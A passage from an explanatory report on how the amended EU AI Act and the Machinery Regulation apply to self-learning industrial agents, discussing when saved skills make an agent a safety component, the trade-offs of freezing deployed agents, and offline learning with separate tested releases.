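As of December 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, don't yet apply. They were due to apply in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in the supply of gas or electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as pressure equipment. The amendment didn't change the exception for learning systems. Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would help them comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

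Under the amendment, AI that only optimises performance, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. The plant agent is probably not a safety component as a scheduler, but probably becomes one with the valve skill. A single saved skill could therefore be enough to bring the agent under the Act, though whether it would count as high-risk depends on what the valve is part of.

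Operators also have a legal reason to freeze their agents. A high-risk system already in service when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a frozen agent keeps the exemption. It is unclear whether acquiring new skills counts as a design change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Machinery has its own EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of equipment that an independent body must assess, two of which concern machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function. The regulation also requires the control systems of self-evolving machines to keep the machines within their defined task and movement space, which is effectively a run-time limit.

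Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term might cover only systems that learn after deployment, or any model that adjusted its parameters during training. On the second reading, the manufacturer would need an independent assessment even if it froze the model.

The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, so a manufacturer should in principle need no separate assessment under that Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components in aviation, but the aviation authorities keep their own approval procedures.

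### Does freezing defeat the purpose?

A frozen agent keeps making the same mistake until its next release, even if it worked out the remedy on the first day. With monthly releases and a week of testing, a lesson would take about 22 days on average to reach the deployed agent. Critics can fairly question how much of the benefit of cumulative learning remains if the agent may not use what it learns in the meantime.

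The usual reply is that only the working copy has to stay fixed. A second copy can study the records continuously, build new skills on old ones and merge what it learns, and the supplier can then test and release the result. Urgent facts, such as a closed runway or a broken pump, can reach the working copy as ordinary inputs if the tests covered such inputs. Waiting may also improve the learning, because language models write better lessons from many records at once than by rewriting the lessons after each job. Engineers already update the Yokkaichi controller through separate releases.

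This answers most of the objection for jobs that change slowly, but offline learning has two drawbacks besides the delay. A copy that only studies records can't try anything out, so for a new valve movement the supplier needs a good simulator or supervised trials on the real plant. The amended AI Act lets member states permit such trials for AI in machinery, under a testing plan agreed with the authorities.

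The other drawback is that agents at fifty plants with different pumps and columns will learn different things. If each plant had its own monthly release, the supplier would have to test 600 versions a year. Merging them into one would leave far fewer to test, but the supplier would have to make sure that a lesson from one plant didn't mislead the agent at another. Run-time limits ease this problem for a skill like controlling the valve, because each agent can adapt to its own column without a new safety test. A skill that nobody has set limits for would still need approval before its first use. Adding one task at a time, as Bieger and Thórisson proposed for air traffic control, would at least keep each of those approvals small.
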